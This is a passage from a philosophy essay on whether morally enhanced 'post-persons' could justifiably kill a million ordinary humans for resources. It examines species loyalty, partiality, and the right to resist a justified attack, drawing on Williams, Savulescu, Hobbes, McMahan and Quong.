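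Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that even a view based on respect for persons leads to their demotion once post-persons exist. On that view, beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities have full moral status, and beings with rudimentary ones have partial status. Terrill claims that post-persons' capacities would be the sophisticated ones and ours would become rudimentary, so we would drop to partial status. This treats "rudimentary" as purely relative. If a few great poets move to a town of ordinary readers, the other residents don't become illiterate. Similarly, a person who could give and weigh reasons before post-persons existed can still do so afterwards, and if that ability was why others had to respect her, they still have to.

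Terrill also explores strengthening the protections of beings with partial status now, as a precaution. Anyone who accepts the rank explanation has a selfish motive to agree, since she may later be one of those beings. But adopting a rule out of fear of post-persons wouldn't by itself show post-persons that it was wrong to ignore it.

Even if Agar is right about everything so far, the hundred million enhanced agents would still need to show that the shared territory offers them a supreme opportunity. He speaks of significant benefits, and notes that even people who accept animal experiments don't want animals to suffer for frivolous reasons. Each enhanced agent's life would become 1% better, so they can call the benefit significant only by adding up a hundred million small gains, which Scanlon's contractualism forbids. Higher status might make each gain count for more, but it doesn't follow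 that the gains may be added together.

### Should anyone create such beings?

Agar expects post-persons to find many uses for mere persons. If post-persons fall ill, we might be their best experimental subjects, since a closely related species makes a useful model of a disease. They might also want the matter in our bodies if, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts, enhanced minds eventually turn everything in the universe into material to think with. Agar does not expect them to compensate us. Scientists use rhesus monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would give a monkey the resulting drugs while human patients were waiting.

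This is why he thinks it would be wrong to create such needy beings. Nobody has a duty to create them, and if they never exist, they have no needs for anyone to neglect. He isn't certain that any of this would happen, but as with climate change, he thinks a moderate probability of a sufficiently bad outcome is reason enough to avoid it.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, notices a flaw in the comparison with monkeys. Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat mere persons, but people do mistreat animals. Agar should therefore have asked how animals would fare if people treated them only in morally justified ways. If morality requires people to compensate animals generously for harming them, animals might be no worse off in such a world than in a world without people. Post-persons who always did what was right might similarly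 leave us no worse off.

This is a good reply to Agar's prediction, but it is of limited use to the million, because nobody can compensate them after killing them. Compensation would have to come earlier, for instance if post-persons had already improved the million's lives so much that even their shortened lives were better than full lives without post-persons. Nothing in the shared-territory case suggests this has happened.

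Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it left mere persons worse off. He imagines a godlike observer looking at a world with all the present animals but no people. Creating people would be bad for the animals, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, so Douglas doubts that creating them would clearly be wrong. Post-persons might have even better lives, and existing people would benefit too if they could become post-persons.

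Agar does seem to consider only the point of view of those left behind. But good reasons for creating someone don't determine what she may do afterwards. It can be right to build a dam that makes some farmers poorer, but its owners still may not drown the farmers to generate more electricity. Douglas's argument could therefore justify creating the hundred million without justifying the killing.

### Would morally better beings do it?

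Crutchfield points out that Agar must also show that post-persons are likely to sacrifice people, because a permission to do so is not enough reason to avoid creating them. A landlord may have a right to evict a sick tenant and never consider using it.

Agar bases his prediction on how people treat animals, and Rakić reaches the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. He cites people's scruples about wiping out chimpanzees or dogs, and the gratitude that post-persons would owe their makers. He offers this argument only as a probable one, unlike his proof that the decision would be morally superior.

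Both arguments describe human behaviour accurately. People would be horrified by a plan to exterminate dogs, but laboratories have tested drugs on dogs for generations. People can be inhibited about destroying a whole species and still be willing to kill many of its members. Rakić's argument therefore protects humanity better than it protects any particular million people. If other less enhanced people lived elsewhere, the hundred million could kill every unenhanced person in their own territory without ending the human species.

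Gratitude would also protect fewer people than Rakić's argument requires. The enhanced may be grateful to the scientists who made them and the voters who funded the work, but the million might have opposed the project or been born a century later. A decent person doesn't kill someone merely because she owes him nothing, so the million need protection that doesn't depend on their having helped the enhanced.

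Crutchfield looks at the best people instead of typical ones. This makes sense if the enhanced are supposed to be morally better, since nobody would use the average person's conduct to predict a saint's. He draws on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who identifies moral exemplars as people we still admire after close observation and reflection. Above all, we admire their acquired concern for others. Leopold Socha, for example, had been a thief, and at first he took money for helping the families in the sewer, but he soon came to see saving them as his mission. He brought them food, medicine, prayer books and candles for the Sabbath, though he could have made a further profit by betraying them.

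Because post-persons would put others first too, Crutchfield expects them to give up opportunities to benefit themselves at our expense. They would also be better than we are at preventing disasters such as catastrophic climate change, which gives us a self-interested reason to create them.

Socha, however, was saving people, and might not have risked his life for chimpanzees. Crutchfield replies that concern widens as moral status rises. Chimpanzees seem to promote the interests of more kinds of beings than dogs do, and people promote the interests of more kinds still, so post-persons should care more about us than we care about animals. But this argument extrapolates from three cases, much as Agar's did, and people sometimes kill animals they care about, as when a farmer nurses a sick calf and sends it to slaughter the following year.

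Crutchfield's boldest reply is that if post-persons behaved quite unlike our exemplars, we would have been wrong about who the best people are, and probably about what moral behaviour is. We would then, he says, need post-persons even more, to correct our mistakes.

Our admiration can be mistaken. People have put up statues to conquerors and slave traders and later been ashamed of them. But anyone who gives this reply abandons Crutchfield's reason for creating post-persons, which was that they would promote our interests. That reason would no longer hold if post-persons were willing to sacrifice us. Correcting our moral beliefs might be valuable, but it would do little for the interests of anyone whom the corrected morality allowed others to kill.

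The reply also depends on the assumption that the beings who behaved this way would be morally better. But their behaviour would itself be evidence that the enhancement had failed, so we needn't conclude that we were wrong about how morally better beings would behave.

Finally, the reply weakens Crutchfield's prediction that post-persons would be kind, because the prediction relies on our picture of moral goodness. If there is a one in ten chance that this picture is badly wrong, there may be up to a one in ten chance that true moral post-persons would not be kind to us. Agar needs only a moderate probability of disaster, which is harder to rule out if people should distrust their picture of goodness.

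Even if the picture is right, putting others first doesn't settle what to do when other people's interests conflict. Suppose one of the hundred million enhanced agents gives his own interests no weight and decides by adding up everyone else's welfare. He ignores the ten units he would gain from the killing, but the other 99,999,999 would still gain 999,999,990 units between them, and the million killed would lose 200 million. His selflessness changes the total by only ten units, so he could vote for the killing, refuse his own share of the resources, and sincerely say that he did it for others.

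Crutchfield allows that post-persons may intervene when people think they are promoting their own interests but are undermining them. An altruist who accepted the conclusion of Metzinger's imaginary machine, that existence is bad for people, could therefore regard killing the million as a kindness to them.

Real exemplars also impose risks on third parties. In occupied Poland, the Germans often executed the whole family of anyone who hid Jews, so Socha endangered his wife and daughter as well as himself. Most people admire him anyway, because the families in the sewer would almost certainly have died without his help, but would think very differently of him if he had handed over one family to make a hundred others slightly more comfortable. A refusal to kill some people for the modest benefit of others would protect the million, but someone can be entirely unselfish without having it.

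## May people put their own survival, or their own kind's, first?

The million could say that they have a right to care more about their own lives, instead of relying on the kindness of the enhanced. Three people might say this and mean different things. A hermit who wants to go on living puts himself first. A dying mother who has accepted her own death but wants her daughter to grow up puts someone she loves first. A childless old man who is also dying, and who wants there to be ordinary human beings in two hundred years' time, puts his species first.

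Few people would criticise the hermit or the mother. The old man's attitude is more controversial, and its best-known defence is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice*.

### Important to whom?

People used to believe that humanity had a special place in the universe. Christians, for example, held that God cared about human beings so much that he became one. Williams thinks this idea of absolute importance is dead or dying, but he also rejects the gloomy opposite view, found in Bertrand Russell's writing about the vast and pitiless universe, that human beings matter very little in the scheme of things. The mathematician Frank Ramsey said the universe's size impressed him less than it did some of his friends. Williams objects instead that people who call human life insignificant talk as if it had failed a test of cosmic significance, when no such test exists.

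Humans can still be important to one another. When people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware the person is. Williams thinks that someone who favours humans in this way claims only that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more from every point of view.

If this is right, the million don't have to show that the universe would be poorer without them. But the hundred million can also say that their own lives are more important to them. Williams was writing mainly about people and animals, and animals can't put a rival point of view into words. When two groups can both appeal to what is important to them, that appeal doesn't settle which of them should give way.

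In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against two critics, Julian Savulescu and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. Savulescu is a personist: he thinks that what matters morally is having the capacities of a person, such as rationality, rather than being human. He replied to Williams in 2009 that personists don't need a cosmic point of view. He argued that someone's pain is bad, and that its badness gives others a reason to relieve it, whether or not they disapprove of it. This is a fair reply, since one can think pain is bad without thinking that it matters to the universe. Grau answers that if such reasons exist, they could include a reason for humans to care about humanity. The dispute over whether reasons depend on people's motives therefore doesn't settle whether species loyalty is justified.

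### Taking on all the suffering in the world

Some utilitarians try to correct people's favouritism by imagining an observer who knows about all suffering and cares about it equally. He resembles Firth's ideal observer but is benevolent rather than dispassionate. Williams doubts that such an observer could guide anybody's actions. Animals inflict much of the world's suffering on other animals, so people who followed the observer should apparently start policing nature. Utilitarians reply that this would be an inefficient use of people's time, but Williams suspects that they are rationalising a more basic sense that the idea is crazy.

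Williams then thinks that taking on the suffering of every creature at once, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare. The observer can't act, but people who really let his experience guide them would annihilate the planet if they could, and any other planet with as much suffering. Williams concludes that it isn't a prejudice to care more about some suffering than about the rest, because nobody could stay sane otherwise. People can extend their sympathy to strangers and animals, but they do so as human beings and not from a viewpoint outside human life.

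Savulescu and Singer both object that this argument works only against negative utilitarianism. An observer who also took on happiness would find much worth keeping, and Singer writes that only an extreme pessimist would expect him to want the planet destroyed. Grau replies that Williams knew about the other versions and chose the simplest because he thought his point applied to all of them. If the observer were anything like a real person, Grau argues, the suffering would torment him so much that the happiness would be little consolation. Grau compares him with Alyosha in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who says he wouldn't create a world in which everyone ends up happy if one small child had to be tortured to death to make it possible.

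Savulescu and Singer have the stronger argument. An observer who went mad with horror would be a poor judge of whether the world should continue, just as a doctor who felt all her patients' pain at once would be a poor judge of whom to treat first. Alyosha's answer also doesn't support ending the world. He refuses to make other people happy through the suffering of an innocent child, which is a reason not to sacrifice the million.

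Including happiness makes the observer less dangerous to the planet as a whole, but if he adds up everyone's welfare, he will still approve of killing the million, just as a total utilitarian does. Williams's doubt about letting such a figure run people's lives therefore still stands, although his prediction that it would lead them to destroy the planet does not.

### Which side are you on?

Towards the end of his essay, Williams imagines meeting aliens. If they attack, he thinks the ethical question is easy, because people will defend themselves. It is harder if the aliens are benevolent but have faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live rather closely with us. Or they might be pleasant to look at and have learned from long experience of running peaceful societies that too much cultural independence leads to conflict. They offer to remove our prejudices and some of our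 cultural peculiarities painlessly. Humans would then divide into collaborators and resisters, and Williams expects the utilitarians to collaborate.

In the last version, the aliens are still benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and they know a lot about human history. They conclude that our prejudices can't be reformed and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone.

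Williams doesn't claim that wise aliens would think this, or that believers in a universal morality would have to agree with them. But if such believers were reluctant to go, he doesn't see how they could be sure their reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice, since they have already dismissed the preference for human beings as a prejudice. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

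The question is meant to bring out an ethical idea people already have. Resisters who call on others to defend humanity appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a small nation might appeal to loyalty when defending its culture against a larger one. People rarely need to spell this loyalty out, because no other creature they know can invoke loyalty to its own species in return. Williams thinks that those who try to justify every part of human life to some higher authority will end up deceiving themselves or hating humanity.

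Williams leaves much unargued. Calling a loyalty ethical doesn't make it a good one, and he accepts that people can argue about the merits of group loyalty. He notices that critically minded people tend to oppose it in dominant groups and support it in subordinate ones, but he doesn't investigate why. If they are right, the million may have a better claim to loyalty than the hundred million, but someone would have to explain why a weaker group's loyalty is more acceptable. Williams also doesn't say how far resisters may go. Loyalty to humanity might justify refusing the aliens' offer but not, for example, poisoning their children.

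The choice between the two sides also leaves out a third kind of resister, who opposes the aliens on a principle they could accept too: nobody may kill harmless people who want to live. Kant and Scanlon both support this principle in the shared-territory case, and neither relies on loyalty to one's species. Williams would ask how she knows she doesn't believe it merely because it suits her. She can test this by imagining that the million have all the weapons and the enhanced are the small minority in their way. If she would still forbid the killing, she isn't just taking her own side.

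Williams adds that people and aliens might share moral principles and still be too different to live together, so their best option might be a non-aggression pact and coexistence at a distance. The two groups in the shared territory could do this fairly easily, since the million use only 1% of the resources.

Singer answers Williams's question directly: "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if this were so, he says, people should have the courage to overrule their tribal instincts and accept it. He is right that asking only which side one is on can excuse almost anything, as many soldiers have shown. But his answer gives no way to recognise such a judge. And in the shared territory, the killing would not prevent any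 great injustice or misery, because the hundred million are already living well there.

Savulescu separates what is moral from what a person has most reason to do. Morality may require a soldier to die for his country, but self-interest might still make it rational for him to desert. Likewise, it could be rational for human beings to resist the aliens even if they were morally required to go. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether believers in universal morality could justify resistance in moral terms.

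Grau is right, though Savulescu's answer still shows that the hermit can refuse to die without being irrational. It doesn't cover the old man, who will die soon anyway and is resisting for the sake of people he will never meet. It also excuses the enhanced, since they too want the resources for themselves. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. If the same is true of the million and the enhanced, neither side has wronged the other, and a bystander has no moral reason to prefer either.

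### The comparison with racism

Singer popularised the word "speciesism". According to *Science and Speciesism*, he defined it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. The word suggests a comparison with racism. A white employer who hires a man because he is white is favouring "one of us", and a rescuer who saves someone because she is human seems to be doing the same.

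Williams answers that racists have seldom treated race by itself as a reason. At first they discriminated without feeling any need to explain themselves. When they did have to explain, they made false claims about intelligence or character, which were at least the kind of claim that could be a reason. But "It's a human being" works as a reason without that kind of support. Williams concedes that this doesn't prove that favoring humans isn't a prejudice.

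Savulescu objects that the difference is an accident of history, because a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually think, not what is possible, and that a fact about us can be deep without being necessary. That may describe human attachment well, but it does little to defend it, because a racist who dropped all his false theories and said he just preferred white people would still be just as racist, even if he was more honest.

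Williams has a better argument. He says the only question there can be in our dealings with other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask for justifications or offer their own. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. This is a real difference between racism and ordinary favouritism towards humans, but it disappears once the other party can ask for justifications and offer their own. Williams says this about his aliens, and it is equally true of the enhanced, so the million can't use the argument to defend any indifference of their own. They can use it against the hundred million, who have decided among themselves how to treat people who can speak for themselves.

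A preference for humans also doesn't require contempt for others. *Slandering Speciesism* points out that people have thought being human is enough to have our moral status, but nobody has thought it is necessary. Film audiences readily accept the aliens in the *Star Wars* bar as moral equals. One of the million could therefore regard the enhanced as her equals, or even her superiors, and still feel closer to her own kind. Racists, by contrast, have generally denied that the people they discriminated against were their equals.

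### What is a species, and why care about it?

Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary. It depends on chromosomes, or on who can breed with whom, and such facts have no moral significance in themselves. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that they don't care about species. Grau, drawing on the philosophers Raimond Gaita and Cora Diamond, answers that people had the idea of a human being long before anyone knew about genes. This everyday idea would cover our silicon neighbours too, so the example shows only that the biological classification doesn't matter.

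Savulescu also thinks that people's behaviour reveals what they really value. People disconnect the feeding tubes of patients who will never regain consciousness, which suggests to him that they value persons rather than human beings. But we also don't eat our dead, as Diamond pointed out in a 1978 article. A corpse has no rationality and would feel no pain, yet most people would be appalled at the idea of eating one. Grau takes this to show that people value humanity in ways that don't reduce to valuing rationality or the ability to feel. He cites a similar example from Elizabeth Anderson, that a child has a right to learn a language but a chimpanzee does not, even if it is clever enough to learn one.

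McMahan, who thinks a being's treatment should depend on its own characteristics, has asked whether such practices cast doubt on his theory or the reverse. The practices can't settle this by themselves, because many deeply rooted customs have been wrong. But they weaken Savulescu's claim to be describing what everyone already cares about. They also help the million's case, because if people respect one another as human beings and not for their mental powers, increasing someone's mental powers doesn't give her a stronger claim to respect.

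Savulescu is willing to accept the opposite conclusion. He leans towards the view that moral status comes in degrees, which he says would give smarter people more of a right to live, and he suggests that there might be reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, calls Savulescu's attack on Williams the most thorough, but readers who can't accept this conclusion have reason to re-examine its premises.

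### How much can loyalty justify?

Savulescu was later more sympathetic to the old man. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) starts from a case in which someone can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or his brother drowning on the other. Most people think he may save his brother. His reason is one of partiality, which means that he has it only because of an attachment he values for its own sake.

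If the man had saved one stranger instead of two because the one shared his race, nobody would excuse him. So some attachments justify partiality and others don't. John Cottingham suggested that partiality is justified if most plausible accounts of human flourishing include it, and that racial partiality fails this test because people flourish better without it. Pugh and colleagues object that Cottingham would have to approve of racism if it ever did help people flourish. They prefer to require that the relationship itself be valuable, and a brother's love is more obviously valuable than a shared skin colour.

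To find out whether membership of a species could also count, they vary Williams's example of the burning building:

- If a permanently unconscious human is in one room and a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person is in the other, they think the rescuer must save the alien.
- If both are persons and only one is human, they think it at least plausible that the rescuer may choose the human.

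Being a person therefore counts for much more than being human, but being human may still break a tie. They suggest this is because humans share a history during which they alone developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals. This gives humans only weak reasons to favor one another. McMahan doubts that there are any such reasons, and thinks that even if there were, they would justify doing only "marginally more" for members of one's own species.

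These reasons have a further limit, which matters more than their strength. The man on the pier may swim past two strangers to reach his brother, but he may not pull a lifejacket off a stranger and give it to him. Partiality affects whom people may help first, but most people don't think it allows them to kill or rob others to benefit those they favour. The hundred million can't justify the killing by their love for their own kind, even if that love is admirable.

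The million don't need partiality to object to the killing, because anybody may object to killing harmless people. They need it to justify smaller choices. A farmer among them who leaves his land to his daughter, although an enhanced stranger would get more welfare from it, is relying on his attachment to her. If he had no children and left the land to a fund for less enhanced people he had never met, he would be relying on something closer to the old man's loyalty, and his reason would be weaker.

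The two groups may also belong to the same species. The enhanced may be the cousins and grandchildren of the million, and they share almost all of the history that Pugh and colleagues describe. If Grau's everyday idea of a human being can include people made of silicon, it can probably include the enhanced too. Loyalty to humanity would then give the enhanced a reason to protect the million. It would not support one of the million who wanted to favour the less enhanced over everyone else, because she would be appealing to loyalty to one group of humans. That is much closer to ethnic loyalty and needs a better defence than Williams's.

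### Survival at any cost

In 2014, Rakić warned against a "survival-at-any-cost bias" in people who would accept compulsory moral enhancement to save humanity from extinction. Rakić and Ćirković extend the point by denying that the survival of the species has to be the highest moral goal. They also argue that it would be a contradiction in terms for humanity to survive by giving up its humanness.

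In 2008, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because those who most needed it would be the least likely to take it. By 2012 they no longer took a firm position on compulsion. They want to prevent "ultimate harm", which Rakić and Ćirković define, following Persson and Savulescu's 2014 reply to Rakić, as an event or series of events that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever.

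Persson and Savulescu have a good answer to the charge of bias, because they speak of preserving "worthwhile" life. Someone with that aim doesn't have to want survival under all conditions, and can agree that a miserable existence under a permanent tyranny might not be worth preserving. The remaining dispute is whether compulsory enhancement would take away so much freedom that life was no longer worthwhile. A machine that deleted people's wishes might take away that much, although compulsory schooling doesn't.

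Rakić's warning applies to people who would sacrifice too much for their own survival. A prisoner who refuses to save his life by betraying his friends values some things above living, but he hasn't given anyone permission to shoot him. The million aren't asking to survive regardless of what happens to others. The enhanced would lose very little by sparing them, and the million could consistently agree that they would have to accept death if the alternative were the death of everyone else.

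Rakić and Ćirković's point about the species is a sound objection to the old man if he thinks the continuation of humanity outweighs everything else. It doesn't apply to the hermit or the mother, whose complaint would be just as strong even if billions of ordinary people lived safely on another continent.

### Values that hold for one species

In *Humanity's End* (2010), three years before the article in which he recommended deferring to superior minds, Agar defended what he called species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. He used it to argue against radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He feared that this would cut people off from experiences that give human lives their meaning.

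Suppose one of the million sings in a village choir. An enhanced neighbour can hear every wrong note and predict the next one, so he would find an evening there unbearable. On Agar's view, such evenings may be worthless for him and still be among the best things in her life. He would be wrong to infer from his boredom that she had little to lose by dying. The ideal selves who despised ordinary life made a similar mistake, and species-relativism explains why their contempt isn't evidence about the value of ordinary lives.

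Agar's two positions are compatible. A person can believe that post-persons would have a higher moral status and still prefer a human life to theirs, just as she can admire a monk without wanting to enter a monastery. Species-relativism gives him another reason not to create post-persons, because people have human lives to lose.

Species-relativism is less useful once the enhanced exist. If the choir has value only for human beings, the enhanced need a separate reason to care whether human beings go on enjoying it. That reason could be that other people's good matters even when one doesn't share their tastes, but this principle holds across species, so the million would be relying on a value that isn't relative to their species. It is also unclear why value should be relative to a species, since people within a species differ too, with some loving solitude and others dreading it.

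### Successors that nobody has built yet

In 2025 and 2026, some writers on AI debated the similar question of whether people should welcome AI systems as humanity's successors if those systems would make the world better. Opponents often compared their preference for human descendants to a parent's preference for her own children. A mother doesn't think strangers ought to love her son more than their own children, so she isn't claiming that he is more important from every point of view. This is Williams's distinction between importance to us and absolute importance.

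Their critics replied that an inborn preference isn't automatically a good one, since people also have inborn urges to hurt their rivals, which they rightly try to restrain. Some added that people might come to love artificial successors as they love their grandchildren. The critics are right that the preference for humans needs more support than being inborn. But their comparison with aggression is unfair, because hurting a rival wrongs someone, while a couple who want human grandchildren needn't harm anybody.

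Pugh and colleagues discuss one kind of support from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. If builders could put up a finer pyramid at Giza only by demolishing the Great Pyramid, many people would refuse, even if they agreed that the new one would be finer. Cohen also thought people could cherish something because of their own connection with it, as a family might keep a battered dining table that a grandfather had made. He applied both ideas to humanity, faults included, though he accepted that a big enough improvement could outweigh these reasons for preserving it.

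Pugh and colleagues suspect that such attitudes may just be a bias towards the status quo. But even a weak preference can justify declining to build successors, because an AI system that doesn't exist has no claim to be created. A total utilitarian would still count the welfare it might have had. Once such systems exist and have interests, their human makers can no longer treat the matter as a choice about what to build.

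## May people resist a decision that is justified?

Suppose the hundred million enhanced people have weighed everything correctly and the killing is right. Suppose also that one of the million people to be killed accepts their verdict. The enhanced still have no authority, so their order gives her no duty to report to the clinic. But perhaps nobody may obstruct an act they know to be right, in which case it would be wrong for her to bolt her door.

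### Hobbes's condemned man

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes would have said yes, although he gave rulers almost unlimited power. In *Leviathan* (1651), he begins with a right of nature, each person's liberty to use his own power to preserve his life. This liberty leads to war, which people escape by agreeing to obey a sovereign. In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes argues that they authorise everything the sovereign does, so he does them no injustice even if he puts an innocent subject to death. But a promise not to defend one's own body is void. Although a subject allows the sovereign to kill him, Hobbes writes, "I am not bound to kill myself when he commands me". Even a justly condemned man may disobey an order to kill himself, to stop resisting his executioners or to go without food or medicine.

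According to *Liberty of Subjects*, a set of Pomona College course notes, Hobbes holds that the sovereign has a right to punish and that subjects have a right to resist punishment. These rights are compatible because the right to resist is only a liberty, which means that a condemned man does nothing wrong by struggling, but the executioner may still hold him down.

On Hobbes's view, each of the million may hide or fight. He denies people the liberty to refuse an order when refusing would defeat the purpose of having a sovereign, as when an invasion requires everyone who can bear arms, but killing the million protects nobody from an enemy. They may also fight together, because Hobbes lets people who all expect death defend one another, even if they have committed a capital crime.

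Hobbes would not allow their friends among the enhanced to join them, because he thinks a subject who fights the sovereign to protect somebody else weakens the power that protects everyone. He also thinks that a rebel who is offered a pardon can no longer plead self-defence, and that it becomes unlawful for him to go on defending the rest. The enhanced could take advantage of this by offering pardons to the best fighters first.

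Hobbes gives the liberty to defend one's life to the guilty as well as the innocent. On his view, a mugger whose victim fights back may kill the victim in self-defence, because the mugger's own life is now in danger. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* describes Hobbes as one of the last people to accept this conclusion. Most people now think the mugger has no right to defend himself against justified resistance. The million therefore need a justification for resisting that does not also apply to the mugger.

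### The bombers and the villagers

The million have done nothing to lose their right to life, but by assumption the enhanced are doing nothing wrong either. McMahan's *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* examines a similar conflict. Five airmen in a just war can stop soldiers from killing 100 civilians only by bombing a target near the border of a neutral country. The explosion will throw debris onto a village across the border and kill its five inhabitants. McMahan stipulates that the raid is justified, that the airmen and the villagers know the facts, and that the villagers would have no duty to sacrifice themselves for the 100 civilians. He asks whether the villagers may use their anti-aircraft weapon against the airmen.

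Most people he has asked think so, and he once defended that answer. He now thinks they are not permitted to shoot, though he doesn't claim his arguments are decisive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two common justifications for harming someone. One is that the person is liable to the harm, which means he has no right against it in the circumstances, as a mugger has no right against his victim's punches. The other is a lesser-evil justification, which applies when the person does have such a right but it is outweighed because harming him prevents something much worse. The bombers have a lesser-evil justification, but the villagers don't, because shooting down the plane would kill five people to save five and leave another 100 to die. The villagers could still justify shooting if the bombers were liable.

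McMahan argues that the bombers aren't liable, because their action is justified. If they were liable, neutral outsiders would be allowed to shoot them down, and so would the soldiers who are about to kill the civilians and whose crimes made the raid necessary. The bombers would also have no right to defend themselves. He finds all of this hard to believe.

Uwe Steinhoff, who thinks the bombers are liable, points out that injured villagers could demand compensation from the bombers, but bombers injured by the villagers' defence could not demand any. McMahan answers with the case of a passer-by who breaks into a house to get insulin for a stranger in a diabetic coma. He thinks the diabetic, who benefits, should pay the owner. Even if the passer-by had to pay, the owner would not have been entitled to injure her to keep his insulin.

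This shows that owing someone compensation doesn't make a person liable to attack. But an owner with plenty of insulin loses little. If the passer-by wanted to take insulin that the owner needed to stay alive, even to save twenty strangers, it would be much less obvious that he had to let her.

McMahan does allow the villagers to save themselves by remotely jamming the plane's bomb doors, although the 100 civilians will then die. He argues that preventing a rescue is easier to justify than killing. A man attacked by a murderer may not throw a grenade that will also kill two bystanders, even if it is his only defense. But if the murderer is a surgeon who alone could save two patients tomorrow, the man may kill him in self-defense, even though the patients will then die.

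If the raid would save enough people, the villagers would have to let it go ahead. The permission to resist also belongs only to them, so a neutral bystander may not jam the doors on their behalf. Helen Frowe is stricter, arguing that people are typically required to save others when they have a lesser-evil justification for doing so, and that morality can't both require a rescue and permit the people it would harm to stop it, even harmlessly.

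McMahan mentions a historical case that seems to favour resistance. The Soviet Union wanted some Finnish territory to help it defend Leningrad, offered a larger area in exchange, and invaded when Finland refused. More than a million civilians later died in the siege of Leningrad, so the danger was real, and we can suppose that the Soviet need was great enough to justify the invasion. Yet almost everyone outside the Soviet Union admired the Finns for fighting. Perhaps they thought that even justified invaders may be killed, but they may just have doubted that the invasion was justified.

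### A personal permission

The philosopher Jonathan Quong agrees that justified attackers aren't liable, but thinks their victims may sometimes kill them anyway. In an interview with Public Ethics Radio, he discussed someone who falls towards a person at the bottom of a well and will crush him unless he kills her first. Neither has done anything wrong. Quong holds that the person at the bottom may kill her, because people must be allowed to give their own lives more weight than those lives have from an impartial standpoint. The permission is personal, so a stranger with no connection to either of them doesn't have it, but the falling person does and may fight back.

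Without limits, such a permission would let people grab a bystander and use her as a shield. Quong therefore rules out saving oneself by using another person's body or anything she has a claim to. McMahan doubts that this is enough. He imagines a man fleeing a killer across a narrow public bridge so unsteady that his running will throw off a woman sitting there. The man isn't using her, since he would escape just as well if she were somewhere else, but few people think he may run. Quong replies that she has a claim to her place on the bridge. McMahan answers that even the owner of the bridge would not be allowed to shake her off.

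Quong could limit the permission to killing people who pose the threat. That would protect the woman on the bridge, but he would have to explain why posing a threat makes such a difference when the wind has blown the falling person down the well.

Quong also allows the victim to kill a justified attacker, at least when this doesn't prevent a rescue. His view therefore doesn't clearly permit the villagers to shoot down the plane before it has saved the 100. He and McMahan disagree more clearly about what the villagers may do afterwards. Suppose the bomb has destroyed its target, and the villagers can stop the debris only with an explosion that will also destroy the plane. McMahan thinks they may not set it off, while Quong's view suggests that they may.

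### What may the million do?

If the million could emigrate, the enhanced would get their resources without killing anyone. A lesser-evil justification requires that there be no less harmful way of achieving the same good, so the mere possibility of leaving would undermine the case for killing them. If they have nowhere to go, they can flee only by hiding. Assuming that the decision is right, the main views imply roughly the following:

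| View | Hiding, or harmlessly blocking the killers | Killing the killers | Help from neutral outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Permissible | Permissible | Not if they are subjects of the same sovereign |
| Steinhoff | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Quong | Permissible | Permissible, at least if it prevents no rescue | They may not kill |
| McMahan | Permissible, unless too many lives depend on the killing | Wrong | Wrong |
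| Frowe | Wrong if it prevents a required rescue | Wrong | Wrong |

The million have a stronger case for resisting than the villagers because nobody's life depends on killing them. If five villagers may let 100 people die, the million may surely let well-off people go without a 1% improvement. They could resist by disabling the locks on the clinic doors, for example. Even on Frowe's argument, they have a duty to let the killing proceed only if there is also a duty to kill people for other people's small gains.

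Quong's permission to give one's own life extra weight has to be fairly large to cover people who resist. A woman who hides keeps 200 units of welfare and deprives a hundred enhanced agents of ten units each, so she has to give her own life more than five times its impersonal weight. If she also kills one of the enhanced, the weight must be about ten times the impersonal one. People who keep their savings when the money could save ten strangers favor themselves to a similar degree, but they don't kill anyone.

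On McMahan's view, an attacker escapes liability only if his action is justified, however sincere he is. If the enhanced are mistaken, they are responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, and the million may kill them in self-defence. If the million gave the decision a 9% chance of being right, as in the earlier example of a 99% reliable judge, they would think it 91% likely that their attackers were liable. McMahan's ban on killing justified attackers would restrain them most if they came to believe the verdict.

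The dormant infection would weaken their case for resisting. Each death might then save a hundred people, and carriers who escaped could spread the disease. They would be killing others as well as preventing a rescue, so McMahan's argument about the bomb doors would no longer apply to them.

McMahan allows that people with a special relationship to the victims might have permissions that neutral outsiders lack. An enhanced man whose mother is among the million might therefore be allowed to hide her. Someone who merely felt loyal to ordinary human beings would have a weaker claim. On Steinhoff's view, by contrast, a neighbouring country could send troops, because anyone may defend innocent people against liable attackers.

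The million would be outnumbered a hundred to one, so fighting might save nobody. Some philosophers defend hopeless resistance to wrongful attacks as a way to protest or uphold one's honour. If the decision is right, honour and protest seem better reasons for refusing to walk to the clinic than for killing the staff.

### Preventing the enhanced from existing

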